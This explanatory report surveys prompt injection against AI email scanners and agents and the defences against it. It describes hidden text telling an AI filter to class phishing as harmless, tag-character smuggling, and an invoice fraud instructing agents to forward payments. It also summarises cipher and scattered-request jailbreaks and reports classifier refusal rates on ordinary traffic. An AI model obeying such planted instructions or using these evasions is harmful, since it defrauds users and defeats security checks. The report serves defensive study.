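Criminals have been hiding instructions to language models in email since at least September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from that month with hidden text, part of which asked any language model checking the email to class it as harmless. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real email targeted AI security tools. Sublime's researchers also found phishing emails padded with dull hidden text to sway AI filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* quotes one of the researchers, Luke Wescott, as saying that the senders are "seeing what they can get away with".

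Other attackers have targeted agents that browse the web. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

By far the largest reported use of tag characters was in an email campaign offering business loans, and it had nothing to do with instructing a model. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) explains that Microsoft had written a search for tag characters to find hidden prompts in email. On 8 February 2026 the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Nearly all the messages came from the loan campaign, which stopped almost completely at weekends. The volume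 fell gradually during March and then sharply after 15 May.

In a sample that Microsoft's researchers examined, the senders had put a single invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding" and had hidden no instructions. The recipient still saw the normal word, but a filter searching for "funding" would not find it, and a trained classifier might split the altered word into unfamiliar tokens. Spammers have long done this with other invisible characters. Microsoft thinks publicity about ASCII smuggling made tag characters better known, which seems plausible, although no one has reported that the senders confirmed it.

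The tag characters don't seem to have helped much against Microsoft's own filters. Over 99% of the messages triggered checks that didn't depend on detecting those characters, such as checks of sender and link reputation. Less thorough filters may have caught fewer messages. The campaign started before its senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

In October 2026 an invoice fraud used tag characters to give instructions to AI agents. Sublime Security saw the campaign on 22 October. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its post about the campaign, dated 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings in detail. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the head or a co-founder of the recipient's company. They included an invoice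 for about $88,000, an expiring discount and a fake earlier conversation.

The senders had also included an instruction for any AI agent that handled the mailbox, written in tag characters inside a white, zero-sized element. They may have used both methods as a precaution, since some programs show unfamiliar characters as boxes or gibberish. The instruction was to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the victim's own company, apparently so that the invoice would reach the people who pay bills. Forwarding an invoice is a routine task, so an agent might have had little reason to refuse.

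Trent does not identify any agent that obeyed the hidden text. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. These tests do not show what an agent with permission to forward mail would have done. The campaign is still evidence that criminals have used the technique, and it came after the July data in which ATLAS rated prompt obfuscation only "Demonstrated".

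Another such attempt that autumn used phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. The security company Barracuda found the emails, according to Mascellino (2026), *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. But in May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims, across all kinds of prompt injection, at only a handful.

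## Defences and what each one misses

Software may clean up an email's characters, decode parts of it and check the result before an AI model reads the email and perhaps acts on it. A disguised instruction can fail at any of these steps, but no single step works against every disguise, and most also cause problems for some harmless text.

### Removing invisible characters

The first defence is normalisation, which for ASCII smuggling mostly means deleting tag characters. This removes a hidden instruction even if no filter would have recognised it. In its September 2026 account of the loan campaign, Microsoft advises doing this before any keyword search and before an email reaches an AI assistant.

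Deleting tag characters in a single pass can leave new ones behind. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, an undated guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how this happens in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If someone nests one pair of halves inside another, deleting the inner pair brings the outer halves together to form a new tag character. In the same way, deleting "noon" once from "nonoonon" leaves "noon". AWS recommends repeating the deletion until the text stops changing, and also deleting stray halves, because some models can put them back together.

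Another option is to block the whole message. AWS describes how to set up its guardrail product to reject prompts and responses that contain tag characters. The user then gets no answer, and AWS tells customers to test for false alarms first.

Deleting tag characters turns the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. Microsoft's first search for tag characters in email kept flagging messages that contained these three emojis. After Microsoft exempted them, most of the remaining hits came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary email that Microsoft treats their presence alone as a strong warning sign.

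Other invisible characters are harder to deal with. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters, and found that 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Only 97 of the 235 are tag characters, so at least 33 of the 130 invisible ones are not. A filter that deletes only tag characters would miss, for example, the zero-width instructions that GPT-5.2 often followed in Graves's tests.

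Some of these other characters have real uses. A zero-width joiner combines the emoji for a woman and a laptop into one picture of a woman at a computer. In several Indic scripts, joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring letters merge, and the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner. A filter that deletes every invisible character would damage some people's ordinary writing. A more careful filter could delete joiners only where they have no use, such as between English letters.

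Normalising characters does not affect white or microscopic text, because it consists of ordinary letters. To detect it, software has to consider what the recipient sees. Microsoft's email filter can capture an image of a message and extract the visible text. Comparing that text with the contents of the file would expose hidden passages, but it would also flag harmless ones, such as newsletter preview lines.

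### Decoding before checking

A guardrail can also decode base64, rot13 and other well-known encodings, then check the result as plain text. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes this in a mitigation for prompt obfuscation. Decoding works only as well as the check that follows it, but it needs little computing power.

A guardrail cannot easily tell which text to decode. The word "noon", for example, is valid base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. The guardrail therefore has to try decoding anything that might be encoded and keep only the results that look like text. Encodings can also be stacked. With ten encodings and up to three layers, there are 1,110 sequences to try.

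Ciphers are a bigger problem because nobody can list them all. A program that tested a billion rearrangements of the English alphabet every second would need about 13 billion years to try all 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶).

That number somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a codebreaker wouldn't try every alphabet. People solve newspaper cryptograms using letter frequencies and short words, and software can do the same if the message is long enough. In the attacks that Rivasseau tested, the prompt also had to teach the model the cipher, so a guardrail that saw the whole conversation would have the key, though it would still need to recognise the key and apply it correctly. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

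### Detecting the disguise itself

A guardrail may be able to tell that a message is in code without decoding it. Rivasseau suggests training a classifier to spot covert communication, harmful or not. Many of the users it flagged would be innocent, so it could block a message without banning the sender.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, October 2025) proposed a much simpler test, dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together. A common word therefore becomes a single token, while a jumble of letters is split into several short ones. As a result, enciphered text has fewer characters per token than ordinary text.

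One example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the original into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. Encoded with a Caesar cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters each. The best threshold for separating ordinary from obfuscated text with this tokeniser was 2.92 characters per token.

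The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each in five ways: base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. The test told disguised prompts from ordinary ones with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy across four tokenisers. It adds almost no computation, because the system has to split the text into tokens anyway.

This accuracy is less impressive in a service where nearly all prompts are ordinary. For each tokeniser, the test scored identically on four of the five disguises, which suggests that nearly all its errors on those four were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the false alarm rate was about 0.8% for GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 8,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but probably not if it blocks the user.

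The false alarm rate could also be higher outside the test set, since computer code, web addresses and product keys probably split into short tokens too. The method had much more trouble telling disguised prompts from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first identifying such scripts with GPT-2's older tokeniser, which splits their characters in a recognisable way. They did not test disguised text in those scripts.

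An attacker might also hide a short coded passage in a long ordinary prompt, which would raise the average. For this case, the researchers propose testing a few tokens at a time. Their example uses a window of five tokens, but an unusual surname could easily fill a window that small.

The test also can't catch a disguise made of normal words, such as the word substitution that Handa and colleagues tested. *PuzzleMask* (Check Point Research, September 2026) showed that requests can be hidden in ordinary prose, with no unusual characters to detect. For such cases, Check Point suggests having a model paraphrase untrusted text, which adds some delay and may reduce accuracy. It also recommends monitoring the model's outputs and actions as well as its inputs.

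### Trained classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers monitor both the prompt and the reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may help with. Their example rules allow explaining school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample requests and answers to match the rules, and the researchers varied these using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks.

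They then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the prompt and learned to block both harmful requests and attempts to set up a coded conversation. The other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. The ten test questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody had submitted a method that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Participants tried encodings and text in images, but the most successful reports mainly used innocent-sounding rewording or very long answers. The prototype was also far too strict to use, since it refused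 about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, was more practical. In an automated test using jailbreak methods held out of its training, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Before grading the replies, the researchers had a model convert any coded ones, such as those in base64, to plain English, so that an attack would not count as a failure merely because its answer was in code. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. A program generated the test attacks, and it may be less inventive than determined people.

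*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past the original design. The attacker either scatters pieces of a request through harmless material and asks the model to reassemble them, or asks the model to disguise its reply. These attacks also made the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, respectively. But the size of the loss varied a lot, and a future attack might reduce performance less.

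Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can miss a disguised reply. Suppose a prompt asks the model to write "bread" whenever it means "noon". A classifier that sees only the reply "meet at bread" can't interpret it, but one that also sees the prompt can. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the reply together with the prompt. They expected this to help against scattered requests too, because the disguise often becomes obvious once the model starts putting the pieces together.

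The combined classifier cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers next ran a cheap classifier on every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the protected model produces as it processes text. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious breaches found by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
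|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

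The savings are clear, but there were too few breaches to rank the systems by robustness with much confidence. If the first and last systems in the table were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. Other results suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions, compared with one on the combined classifier and none on the final system, which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours.

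However, the testers in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, and experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system might also do worse against experts.

The probe could be especially useful against obfuscation, because a model that has understood a disguised request may show signs of this internally even when an outside classifier can't decode the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an outside classifier made different mistakes and did better together than either did alone. That result is for jailbreaks in general, so it doesn't establish how well a probe handles ciphers.

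These classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. Rivasseau reports that enciphered requests got past commercial classifiers, but the published example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerned a conventional bomb, which Anthropic's classifiers may not be meant to block. A classifier trained on weapons questions is also unlikely to flag a hidden instruction to forward an invoice.

### Making the model reason first

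Rivasseau's 2026 paper suggests requiring models to reason before they answer, so that they restate an enciphered request in plain English, where their safety training applies. The evidence for this defence is still limited, because the paper does not properly test the attack with reasoning enabled and leaves that to future research.

Some of Anthropic's newest models do not let developers turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if someone tries, as does Mythos Preview. Rivasseau describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's first model to do this, but Mythos Preview came earlier. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 allow developers to turn reasoning off except at the two highest effort settings, which control how much work the model does. Sonnet 5 allows it at every effort setting. Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary "off" setting but has another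 that skips the reasoning before an answer.

A model may skip reasoning on some requests even when its reasoning can't be turned off. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that the model decides whether a request needs reasoning and may answer simple ones directly. Developers can also discourage reasoning in the prompt. An enciphered request probably looks complicated enough to trigger reasoning, but adaptive thinking doesn't guarantee it.

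Docker, whose software lets developers build agents on several companies' models, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models have a setting that actually turns reasoning off.

Reasoning takes time, and Anthropic charges for it at the same rate as the answer. Rivasseau notes that some customers may not be able to afford it on every request. Reasoning may also do little against prompt injection, because a model can decode a hidden instruction, find nothing harmful in it and carry it out. Reasoning might even help a model decode text it would otherwise have ignored.

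### Limiting what an agent can do

The last defence is meant to limit the damage from disguised instructions that get through. It applies the principle of least privilege, which computer security has used since the 1970s. Under this principle, a program gets only the access it needs for its job. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward an invoice, however well an attacker has hidden the instruction.

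ATLAS applies this principle in several mitigations. In PromptRiskDB's copy, AML.M0026 covers agents that serve several users or have more access than an ordinary user. It recommends setting permissions by role and other attributes, and links this to attacks that misuse an agent's tools. PromptRiskDB's *Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration* covers agents that act for one person, and includes withdrawing an agent's access once it is no longer needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, names prompt injection as one way that agents can come to act outside their intended scope.

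A stricter approach adjusts the agent's permissions according to what it has just read. For example, an assistant might normally be free to forward mail but need the user's approval once it has opened a message from outside the company. In the October 2026 invoice fraud, such an assistant would have had to ask before forwarding the invoice, even if no filter had detected the tag characters.

Tests by Graves suggest that removing an agent's ability to run code can also make it harder for the agent to decode hidden text. An agent that only sorts email may not need to run code.

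These limits make agents less useful, and frequent requests for approval can lead people to approve them without reading. Approval also works poorly if the person can't understand the request, as with the base64 command in the Cursor demonstration. An approval request should therefore show the decoded command and explain its effect.

Permission limits do little against attacks that need no special access. A chatbot without tools can still answer an enciphered question that it should refuse. In Gibney's test, hidden text changed the payment details in an email summary, and the assistant needed only permission to read the email.
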